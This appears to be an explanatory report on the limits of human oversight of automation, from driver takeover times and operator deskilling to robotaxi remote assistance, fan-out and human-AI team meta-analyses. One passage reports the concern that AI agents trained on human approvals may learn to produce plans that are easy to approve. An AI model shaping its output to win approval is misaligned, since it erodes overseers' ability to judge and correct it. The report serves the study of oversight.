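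Even an attentive supervisor may be unable to judge a computer's decisions. A company usually installs the computer because it decides faster than a person or takes more factors into account, so the operator can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator and the computer disagree, the operator has to overrule a system that the company chose for its better judgement. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". One remedy is to make the computer decide by methods and at a speed that a person can follow, but this can be less efficient, so the need for supervision limits the system's performance even when there is no fault.

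### Taking over in time

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) analysed 129 studies of how long drivers need to resume control. On average, drivers took over sooner in urgent situations, or if they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They also took over sooner when alerted by a sound or vibration than when given only a visual signal or none. Drivers holding a device or doing a visual task took longer. Age had no consistent effect.

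Earlier takeovers influence later ones, so average times from experiments that repeat the event probably underestimate how long a car owner will take. A participant may face several takeovers in an hour, while an owner may face the first one after months of uneventful driving.

Carmakers also need to know about the slowest drivers, and the meta-analysis found that longer average times went with a wider spread. As an invented example, suppose drivers need 3 seconds on average to take over, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds and a tail of much slower responses. If the car gives 7 seconds' warning, about 2 drivers in 100 will be late. If a distracting task doubles both the average and the spread, about 29 in 100 will be late, even though the average is only 6 seconds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, similarly warn that the meta-analysis used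 each study's mean time, so individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers.

A longer warning helps only up to a point. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, describes a trade-off between giving drivers enough warning for safety and comfort and giving them so much that they become less alert. The car also has to detect the problem early enough to give the warning. When it doesn't, for example because a sensor misses an obstacle, the driver has to notice the fault unaided.

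Some plant failures develop within a few seconds and without warning, too quickly for any supervisor to respond. Bainbridge concludes that these failures require a reliable automatic response, and that engineers should not build the plant if they cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Acting correctly

Drivers can take over quickly and still handle the car badly. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues measured takeover times but not how well drivers handled the car afterwards. Sekadakis and Yannis looked at both in a review of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*. According to a summary by NRSO, a road safety observatory in Athens, shorter takeover times went with stronger lengthways and sideways acceleration and less steady lane-keeping. Haste may be the cause, but urgent situations could also explain the link,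 since they make drivers respond sooner and leave less room for a gentle manoeuvre.

Drivers who rarely drive may also get worse at it. Bainbridge argues that people lose physical skills they don't use, starting with the fine adjustment of how strongly and when to act. The strength and timing of corrections determine whether a control loop is stable. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level with a few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After months of monitoring, the experienced operator may behave like the inexperienced one. If the process then starts to swing, the operator can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too strong. The operator also takes over when something is already wrong, and so needs more skill than usual.

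Bainbridge worried most about the next generation of supervisors. Those working in 1983 could draw on their experience of running plants by hand. Their successors would never get that experience, and classroom teaching without practice would not replace it.

The clearest recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. It also concerns detection, a skill supervisors need, more than manual control.

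*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects further signs of skill loss among people who use AI for office work and programming. These include weaker critical thinking and, in one early study, reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. This evidence is much less relevant to control. People writing essays do not monitor a plant or take over from automation, and a change in brain connectivity does not show that someone would respond worse to an emergency.

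### Does more automation make the supervisor worse?

Mica Endsley, an American researcher who developed much of the theory of situation awareness, generalized these problems into what she calls the automation conundrum. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) states that adding automation and making it more reliable lowers operators' situation awareness and makes them less likely to be able to take over when needed. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* (2016), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, lists the causes as complacency, excessive trust and boredom, all of which get worse as the automation improves.

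The conundrum concerns the supervisor's performance, and a system can improve even as its supervisor gets worse. Suppose a machine fails in 1 per cent of cases and its supervisor corrects half of those failures, leaving 0.5 per cent uncorrected. If an improved machine fails in 0.1 per cent of cases and its less attentive supervisor corrects only a fifth, uncorrected failures fall to 0.08 per cent. They rise only if the share left uncorrected grows by a larger factor than the failure rate shrinks. For example, if the failure rate halves from 1 to 0.5 per cent but the uncorrected share triples from 10 to 30 per cent, uncorrected failures rise from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent of cases. The system can also get worse if operators come to rely on the machine in conditions it cannot handle, because it then fails more often.

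The effect of automation also depends on which functions the machine performs. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* describes an experiment in which 30 people worked on a simulated control task, with different combinations of person and computer monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Having the computer carry out actions gave the largest benefit in normal operation but hurt recovery after a failure. Having it select the options reduced workload and improved situation awareness, contrary to a simple reading of the conundrum, but barely raised performance. When person and computer generated options together, they did clearly worse than either did alone, a relative cap that arose without an emergency or a sudden takeover.

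Onnasch, Wickens and others published a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the degrees within each experiment and calculated how closely the ranking matched performance, from −1 for the opposite order to +1 for the same order.

| Measure | Correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | +0.51 |
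| Performance after it failed and the person took over | −0.34 |
| Workload as operators rated it | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |

More automation therefore helped in routine operation and hurt when people had to resume manual control. The team found no intermediate degree of automation that gave the benefit without the harm. The trade-off was sharpest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In experiments that crossed this boundary, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. This is probably because people who choose the actions themselves have to keep up with the situation. The finding supports leaving some of the choice to the operator if a return to manual control is a serious concern.

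The −0.90 figure should be treated with caution, because only six experiments crossed the boundary and not all of them measured performance after a failure. Ranks also show whether performance rose or fell, but not by how much. More broadly, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in a complex workplace, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave unpredictably. Most of the 18 experiments used students, so the pattern is better established for novices in simulators than for control-room crews.

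An experiment with professional pilots gives some direct support for leaving the operator part of a task. *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (Hancock, 2013) describes how 12 pilots kept a simulated aircraft on course, watched a set of lights and gauges, and attacked targets on the ground. A computer found and identified each target, then either fired (full automation) or left the firing to the pilot (partial automation). Pilots responded to abnormal lights and gauges in 3.28 seconds on average with partial automation and 3.81 seconds with full automation, but they held their course more accurately with full automation.

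Hancock recommends leaving the decision to fire with the pilot. The results only weakly support this, since each arrangement was better at one of the two remaining tasks and both differences were barely statistically significant. Each automated trial lasted six minutes, too short for much loss of vigilance. When the fully automatic system chose a wrong weapon, all but one of the pilots reported it, so the experiment hardly tested how people cope with a fault they do not expect. Pilots did as well as they did partly because Hancock told them beforehand they would have to count the correctly destroyed targets.

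### When a supervisor reduces errors

A supervisor can cause errors as well as prevent them, by overruling a machine that was right. Let *f* be the share of cases in which the machine fails, *r* the probability that the supervisor rescues a failure, and *w* the probability that the supervisor wrongly overrides a correct action. The machine alone has an error rate of *f*. With a supervisor, the errors are the failures that nobody rescues plus the correct actions that the supervisor spoils:

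error rate with supervisor = *f*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *f*)*w*

This is lower than *f* only if

*f*·*r* > (1 − *f*)·*w*

The left side is the share of all cases that the supervisor rescues, and the right side is the share the supervisor spoils. The table shows the result for a supervisor who rescues half of all failures and wrongly overrides 1 per cent of correct actions.

| Errors by the machine alone | Errors with the supervisor |
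|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9% |
| 2% | 1.98% |
| 1% | 1.49% |
| 0.1% | 1.05% |

The break-even point is a failure rate of *w*/(*r* + *w*), or just under 2 per cent here. The same supervisor, performing equally well with both, nearly halves the errors of a poor machine but multiplies those of an excellent one by ten, because the excellent machine fails so rarely that even occasional wrong overrides outnumber the rescues. To help a machine that fails once in 1,000 cases, this supervisor could wrongly override no more than about one correct action in 2,000. If Endsley is right that *r* also falls as the machine improves, the limit is even lower.

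This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If an unrescued failure is *c* times as harmful as a wrong override, the condition becomes *c*·*f*·*r* > (1 − *f*)·*w*. The supervisor is then worth having if such a failure is more than about twice as harmful as a wrong override at a failure rate of 1 per cent, or more than about 20 times as harmful at 0.1 per cent. A wrong override that stops a train for two minutes does little harm compared with a collision, so a supervisor could be worthwhile on a railway even if the number of errors rises. In an emergency manoeuvre on the road, a wrong override may cause the collision that the machine was avoiding.

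### A heart-sound AI that gradually failed

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when a system's performance drops without warning. The task was diagnosis rather than control. Participants classified recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal and could replay each one as often as they liked. The study therefore tests whether people notice and understand a malfunction, but not whether they can take over under time pressure.

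The researchers recruited 48 people they describe as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recordings with recommendations from an AI system, which they were told had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the recommendations so that 90 per cent were correct in the first ten cases, 60 per cent in the next ten, 50 per cent in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

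Participants' average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. They did worse than the system alone in the first block, when it was 90 per cent accurate, but made up for some of its errors in the last, when it was failing. Only six of the 48 said afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

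These figures can be used to check the break-even rule. In the last block every recommendation was wrong, so the 58 per cent accuracy is also the rescue rate. In the first block, participants made errors about 19 per cent of the time, which means they rejected between 10 and 21 per cent of the correct recommendations, depending on how many wrong ones they caught. If they caught 58 per cent of the wrong ones there too, they rejected 16 per cent of the correct ones, and the AI would have had to be wrong more than about one time in five for them to do better than it. The results fit this estimate: participants did worse than the AI when it was wrong 10 per cent of the time and better when it was wrong 40 per cent of the time. The check is rough because people may become more willing to disagree as recommendations get stranger.

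Half of the participants had to give their own classification before they saw the AI's. The researchers expected this to keep them from simply adopting its answer, but it brought no overall improvement. In the last block, those who classified first were right 52 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the recommendation first. Individuals varied so much that this gap could be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that classifying first did not help than that it did harm.

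The accuracy of participants' initial classifications did not decline significantly over the trial. From the second block onwards, these classifications were more accurate than the ones participants made after seeing the AI's advice, so participants would have done better to keep their first answers. Their confidence in their own classifications fell anyway, and it fell earlier than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI because they had heard how accurate it was.

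The order of the blocks was the same for everyone and the decline was unusually steep, so the trial does not show how doctors would respond to an occasional or gradual fault in a clinic. It also cannot separate the effects of the wrong recommendations and the mismatched pictures in the last block. Doctors in a clinic would have other information about the patient, which could help them catch errors, but less time to use it.

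### Can better design solve the problem?

Mitchell and colleagues accept most of this evidence but blame the way companies build and use automated systems. Their position paper concerns AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks and ask a person to approve some of the steps. They summarize the problem as "oversight degrades the overseer". People who approve one request after another stop reading them closely, and if developers then train the agent on those approvals, it may learn to produce plans that are easy to approve. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to treat a supervisor's ability to concentrate as seriously as the agent's abilities.

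Mitchell and colleagues propose a package of remedies but did not test it. Developers could require approval only for decisions that need human judgement, group related actions for review and make people record their own view before seeing the agent's. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, have them regularly work without AI and stop rewarding them for speed. Evidence from other kinds of automation supports some of these remedies much better than others.

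Alerts have the strongest support. Sekadakis and Yannis estimate that takeover alerts reduce takeover time by 64.7 per cent and that head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, reduce it by 14.8 per cent. Alerts also make the break-even rule easier to meet, because a supervisor who intervenes only after an alert has fewer chances to spoil a correct action. But these gains depend on the machine detecting its own fault, and the heart-sound AI gave no such signal.

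Practice probably helps as well. Drivers who have already taken over once respond sooner the next time, and Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or else giving them time on a simulator. Simulators can reproduce only faults that somebody has thought of, so training for unknown faults has to teach general strategies. Bainbridge also noted the irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice at work. Breaks and rotation fit what researchers know about vigilance, though a half-hour limit would mean rotating operators very often.

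Recording one's own view first did not help in the heart-sound trial. That trial does not rule it out for other tasks, and Schlicker and colleagues think it might still preserve diagnostic skill. It also takes time, which a doctor may have but the driver of a swerving car does not. According to *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), attempts to improve joint performance by explaining an AI's output have had mixed success, and most studies of people working with AI are short and done in laboratories. Mitchell and colleagues agree that explanations are not enough, because people seldom study them closely and may trust a wrong answer more when it comes with one.

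They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the supervisor catches them. This would measure *r* directly, which few organizations can do now, and a run of misses could trigger a break or retraining. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors might therefore raise both *r* and *w* in the break-even rule. Employers would need to plant few enough errors to avoid this, and to measure wrong overrides as well as missed errors.

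Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, are more sceptical of the whole approach. They extend Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes the problem worse, to the standard remedies of training, procedures and design. In Bainbridge's example of procedures, companies train operators to follow instructions, but no instructions cover every event, so the companies then rely on operators to use their intelligence to fill the gaps. Endsley's guidelines also reflect the limits of design. Besides clear displays and obvious changes of mode, they include using automation only where necessary, so that people stay engaged. This means giving up some automation and whatever it would have added to routine performance.

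Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that better AI will make human oversight unnecessary. They argue that the objection relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that flexible systems will always fail sometimes. The break-even rule makes the objection harder to dismiss, because once a machine fails less often than *w*/(*r* + *w*), a supervisor adds more errors than they prevent, even if the machine is still imperfect. Design can lower that threshold by raising *r* or reducing *w*, but it has to keep improving as the machine improves.

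Some of the monitoring may be better done by people other than the operator. A doctor who sees ten cases can hardly tell a system that is wrong once from one that is wrong twice, especially without knowing the right answers. A hospital or manufacturer can compare thousands of recommendations with later diagnoses and detect a much smaller change in the error rate. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers share responsibility for detecting malfunctions. The same approach could catch a fault that develops over weeks in a fleet of cars or insulin pumps, but it cannot help a driver whose car has just stopped detecting the lane.

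## How many machines one person can direct

A company gains little from automating cars if each one needs a full-time supervisor. The savings come when one person can look after ten cars or a hundred. But with enough cars, some have to wait for that person's decisions, and adding more eventually stops increasing throughput.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, describe a simple robot crossing a field of trees and rocks. The user gives it a compass direction, and it travels until it meets an obstacle, where it stops and waits. Its neglect time is how long it works acceptably well without attention. The interaction time is how long the user needs to get it going again. Fan-out, the number of machines one operator can keep working effectively, follows from the two:

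fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose the neglect time is 9 minutes and the interaction time is 1 minute. After helping one robot, the operator has 9 minutes to help nine others before the first one stops again, so the fan-out is 10. A remotely driven car has a neglect time close to zero and a fan-out of about 1.

Interaction time includes picking a robot, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and turning the plan into commands. The first two steps get harder with more robots, which lengthens the interaction time in the formula. Olsen and Goodrich think the effort of understanding each new situation probably limits fan-out most, however capable the robots are. Neglect time also depends partly on the person, because users who distrust a robot step in sooner.

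Interaction time is hard to measure directly, since an operator staring at a screen may be planning or daydreaming. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead give the operator more robots than anyone could handle, count how many are working on average, and solve the formula for interaction time. If the robots have a neglect time of 9 minutes and a fan-out of 7, each interaction takes 1.5 minutes. This method can mislead if the task doesn't have enough work for all the robots. For example, a search for two targets will never occupy more than two robots.

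### Waiting for the operator

*On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues, 2010) points out that the formula describes ideal conditions. The formula assumes that the operator serves the robots one after another, with no false alarms. Real machines stop at irregular times, so sometimes three need help at once, and at other times the operator has nothing to do and can't save that time for later.

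Queueing theory gives the size of the loss. In the table, the two times still average 9 minutes and 1 minute, but both vary at random (with an exponential distribution).

| Machines | Average number working | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 48% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 83% | 2.0 |
| 15 | 8.8 | 98% | 5.3 |
| 20 | 9.0 | Over 99% | 10.0 |

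With ten machines, the formula predicts that nine will be working while the operator helps the tenth. In the random version, only 7.5 work on average, and a machine waits two minutes for one minute of help. Doubling the fleet to 20 adds only 1.5 working machines. Yet the operator with ten machines is still idle for a sixth of the time, which a manager could easily mistake for spare capacity.

The table also assumes that the operator knows at once which machines need help. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell dropped that assumption in a 2008 study of simulated uncrewed aircraft. They counted the time each aircraft waited for the operator to notice that it needed help, finish with other aircraft, and then understand the situation and respond. Including these waits cut the predicted number of aircraft per operator by up to 67 per cent, and failure to notice was the main cause. Even when operators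 only had to handle exceptions, failure to notice reduced the estimate by 36 per cent. A machine that detects its own faults and alerts the operator avoids the delay in noticing.

### Why faster machines may not help much

A person's share of the work also limits how much a system gains from faster machines. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, of which the machine works for 95 and a person for 5. A machine ten times as fast finishes its part in 9.5 minutes, but the person still takes 5, so the job takes 14.5 minutes and the speed-up is about 6.9. If the person's share of the original time is *h* and the machine becomes *s* times as fast, then

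speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

When *h* is 5 per cent, a machine 100 times as fast gives a speed-up of 16.8, and no machine can give more than 20. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about programs that can only partly run in parallel.

The same 5 minutes limit the fan-out. With the original machines, one person can serve 20, which together finish 12 jobs an hour. If the machines are ten times as fast, the person must return to each one after 9.5 minutes, so the fan-out falls to 2.9 and the output stays at 12 jobs an hour. The owner can buy fewer machines, but only a shorter human step or a second person will raise output.

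Olsen and Goodrich note that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. This raises its neglect time and fan-out, even though it also takes longer to cross the field. A high fan-out therefore doesn't prove good performance.

All of this assumes that the machine stands still while the person works. If it can safely keep going during that time, the person's time no longer adds to the cycle.

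### Robotaxis and their remote assistants

Companies that run driverless vehicles try to design their systems this way. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told US Senator Edward Markey that if a truck asked for help and got no answer, it would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, uses a shared pool of remote assistants who do not watch particular cars. When a car's software encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to the pool, and an assistant with the right training answers. The assistant may check whether the car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle, and the software can accept or reject the advice. In a letter to Senator Edward J. Markey, Waymo reported that requests are answered in "a matter of seconds" on average and that the software resolves the vast majority of them before an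 assistant responds. Waymo's assistants do not steer, although some have a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, which they had used only in training. Tesla lets its remote operators drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Markey's office on seven companies' replies.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one agent for every 43 cars. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* contrasts this with China, where regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule. Waymo's ratio may have changed since, because its fleet had grown to roughly 4,000 by October, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have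 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026).

The figure of 43 also counts cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove over four million miles a week in February, or about 24,000 miles in an average hour. If they averaged 20 miles an hour including stops, about 1,200 were on the road at once, or 17 for each agent. On that assumption, agents could attend to each car for at most about 6 per cent of its driving time, and the true share is lower because they also spend time waiting for requests and dealing with collisions.

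The figures 43 and 17 reflect how many people Waymo employs, not a measured fan-out, and that staffing may include too large a reserve or too small a one. An outsider would need to know how often the cars send requests for help to calculate neglect time, and all seven companies refused to give Markey's office that information.

Brief advice from someone who has just been connected to a car can also be wrong. Markey's office cites a federal investigation into a Waymo that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The companies had all given assurances that their software would reject dangerous advice. This case shows that the software's check can fail, though not how often.

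### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but in some cases the software also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The car waits at the junction for the answer, an arrangement that is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

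According to Waymo's (2026) filing to California's transport regulator, its cars encountered dark traffic signals from about noon and had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, their requests for confirmation rose well above the usual volume. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm. The sun had set just before five, so darkness and evening traffic may have made the junctions harder for the software to judge, although Waymo does not give this explanation.

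A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose the available agents can answer 40 requests a minute and 50 arrive. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait seven and a half minutes for an answer that takes an agent seconds to give. If requests then fall to 30 a minute, the backlog takes another half hour to clear. Average request rates from ordinary periods don't predict a surge like this, because the requests all have the same cause.

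Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. The company recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation queue.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most were reported between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped taking passengers. One stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another held up a city transit vehicle for 41. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. SFCTA,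 the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Robotaxis also blocked one another, as Stanford CIS noted, so the order in which agents freed them mattered. An agent who deals with each car separately may free one that still has nowhere to go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the power cut, acknowledges the backlog and says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. This is good evidence that waiting for human confirmation capped throughput, since most of the cars could physically continue and Waymo itself attributes delays to the wait. It is weaker evidence that the confirmations were unnecessary. Readers could judge that only if Waymo published how often its agents told a car not to go and what the car would have done without them.

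Other shared causes produce the same kind of surge. KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes how robotaxis run by Pony.ai pulled over at the same time during a hailstorm in Beijing in September 2025. Although the cars had stopped safely, a remote assistant spent several hours checking them and calling the passengers still inside. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, block roads and disrupt communications across the whole city, so a staffing level's success on an ordinary Saturday would be little evidence that it would be enough in an earthquake.

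### One commander and a hundred drones

Military researchers have pushed the number of machines per person much higher. DARPA's OFFSET programme aimed to let small infantry units use swarms of up to 250 drones and ground robots in cities. In its final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one commander from the team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN directed a swarm of more than 100 robots.

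Nobody could steer that many robots individually, so the commander, wearing a virtual-reality headset, chose prepared tactics, such as surrounding a building, and software assigned robots to each part of the tactic. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and two colleagues estimated the commander's workload during the missions from body sensors and other measurements. The workload often exceeded their threshold for overload, but the commander completed the missions. The exercise shows that one trained person can direct a hundred robots for a limited time. This is not a fan-out of 100 in Olsen and Goodrich's sense, because the commander attended to groups and the mission did not need every robot to keep working.

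In January 2026, Chinese state television reported that one soldier had controlled more than 200 drones in a test. Swarms used in combat have been smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian troops were using swarm software from a company called Swarmer, usually with three drones at a time. The software cut the crew from nine people to three, which tripled each person's output but still left one person for every drone. In combat, crews also have to deal with jamming, losses and confirming targets, which a demonstration can leave out. The number of drones in the air is therefore a poor measure of human capacity unless we also know how many decisions people made and how many staff supported them.

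### Metro lines before and after

Metros can run trains closer together when they replace the driver on each train with a few people in a control room. Paris converted Line 1 in 2011 and 2012, and the shortest interval between trains fell from 105 seconds to 85, which raised the maximum from about 34 trains an hour to 42. Nuremberg finished converting its U2 line in 2010, which cut the interval on the busiest section from 200 seconds to 100.

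Removing drivers may not explain all of these gains, because both cities also installed new train control systems and bought new trains, and Paris added doors along the platform edges. Lines with a driver in every cab have matched much of the improvement. London's Victoria line runs a train every 100 seconds at peak times, with a computer driving between stations and a person working the doors, and Moscow has run trains every 90 seconds. Compared with these lines, removing the driver may account for only a few of the 20 seconds saved in Paris. Braking distances and the time passengers take to get on and off limit a busy line whether a person or a computer drives.

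The clearer benefit is in staffing. A metro operator can add a driverless train when a crowd leaves a stadium, without having to find a driver. When a strike closed most of the Paris metro in December 2019, lines 1 and 14 kept running because they were driverless. A metro is also an unusually easy place for one person to direct many machines, because the trains run on closed tracks and one that can't continue can usually stop where it is without blocking emergency vehicles.

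### Ways to raise the limit

The most direct way to raise fan-out is to build machines that need help less often. Waymo reports that its cars' requests per mile have fallen as the software has improved. But the problems that remain are likely to be the hard ones. If neglect time doubles from 9 minutes to 18 while interaction time triples from 1 minute to 3, fan-out drops from 10 to 7. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot that takes instructions in formal logic. It could work alone for a long time, but writing the instructions might take more time than the user saved.

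Software can also shorten each interaction by choosing which machine the operator should help next. A simple rotation gives every machine a turn but may leave an urgent one waiting. Sending the operator to the machine that seems to need help most works better if the software judges need well. This can fail, as Olsen and Goodrich describe, when a robot with a broken wheel makes no progress and so keeps returning to the top of the list, even though the operator ought to abandon it.

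Batching lets one decision cover many machines. If a 2-minute command restarts a group of ten robots for 9 minutes, the formula gives a fan-out of 5.5 groups, or 55 robots, instead of the original 10. Swarm commanders rely on batching, and Waymo has adopted a version since the power cut. Its staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives every car there the context it needs and reduces separate requests. But a mistake also spreads to every machine in the group. A region marked as blacked out may contain a junction where the lights still work or a police officer is directing traffic, and each car then has to recognize the exception itself.

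Under approval by exception, the machine acts unless a person vetoes the action in time, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. Machines no longer wait in a queue for approval, but some actions may go unreviewed. If machines propose 12 actions a minute and each takes 10 seconds to review, the operator can review only six, and the other six go ahead without review. Designers can direct the operator to the riskiest actions if the software can identify them. This arrangement suits actions that can be reversed later, such as a change of route. It is less suited to a drone firing a weapon, because the human check may be there specifically to prevent unreviewed shots.

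A company can also employ more people, or train other staff to help during a surge. Waymo's pool already lets agents who are idle when one city is quiet handle requests from cars in another. Employing enough agents for the worst evening of the year would leave most of them with little to do on other days, so San Francisco's agencies asked the regulator to require broader emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in joint exercises with the city.

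## What experiments on human-machine teams have found

More staff can answer a machine's requests sooner, but their decisions may be no better than the machine's own. Testing this requires separate scores for the person, the machine and the team, and few experiments on control tasks report all three. Most of the evidence on human-machine teams comes from hundreds of these comparisons in judgement tasks, such as spotting fake reviews or naming birds in photographs.

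### Better than the person, worse than the better partner

In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments. They searched for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023, found 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported all three scores. These papers described 106 experiments, which gave 370 comparisons.

Some of the experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted each comparison to a common scale called Hedges' g:

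g = J · (average team score − average baseline score) / s

Here, s is the standard deviation of the scores, pooled across the two groups, and J is a correction factor slightly below 1 that keeps small experiments from exaggerating the difference. A g of 0.5 means the team scored half a standard deviation above the baseline.

On average, the teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a result called human augmentation. But they did worse than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), so they did not show synergy. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, the average team would score 6.4 points above the person alone and 2.3 points below the better partner alone.

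The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. Teams outperformed both people alone and the AI alone when people were the stronger partner (g = 0.46). When the AI was stronger, teams did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54) but much better than people alone (g = 0.74). A company that compares its teams only with unaided staff would therefore see the largest gains where the AI would have done better alone.

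One of the experiments found both patterns with AI systems of equal accuracy, as MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* also describes:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. For example, people who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones have little basis for overruling an AI that can distinguish them.

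The type of task also mattered. Teams showed a loss in performance when they chose among fixed options (g = −0.27) and a gain when they created something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The gain comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no clear difference.

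These averages are a poor guide to any particular system. About 98 per cent of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments rather than sampling error, and the factors that the researchers examined explain only part of it. The comparison itself makes synergy look slightly rarer than it is. When the person and the AI are about equally good, chance decides which one scores higher in a given experiment, so the higher score tends to overstate the better partner's true ability. The analysis also leaves out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, where a team might be most useful.

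### The 2026 update

Vaccaro and colleagues had AI agents do most of the work for AutoAnalysis, their October 2026 update on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or computer code). The agents collected 15,495 records, read the promising papers and extracted results from 420 of them, almost none of which were in the earlier set.

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
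| Team against the better partner | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |

The pattern held as experiments moved from mostly older kinds of AI to generative AI. The update does not show that the shortfall grew, because the confidence intervals overlap and leaving out eight unusual experiments reduces it to −0.20. The estimate also rests on only 54 of the 451 experiments, which may differ from the rest in other ways. Since the update includes only peer-reviewed papers, many of the models tested were probably well behind the best available by October 2026.

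The automated method could introduce errors. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and so did an AI agent built on a different company's model. The agent agreed with 90 per cent of the screening decisions and 83 per cent of the final decisions to include a paper, and found no wrong figures in its sample. The researchers call their checks a sanity check and want larger independent audits.

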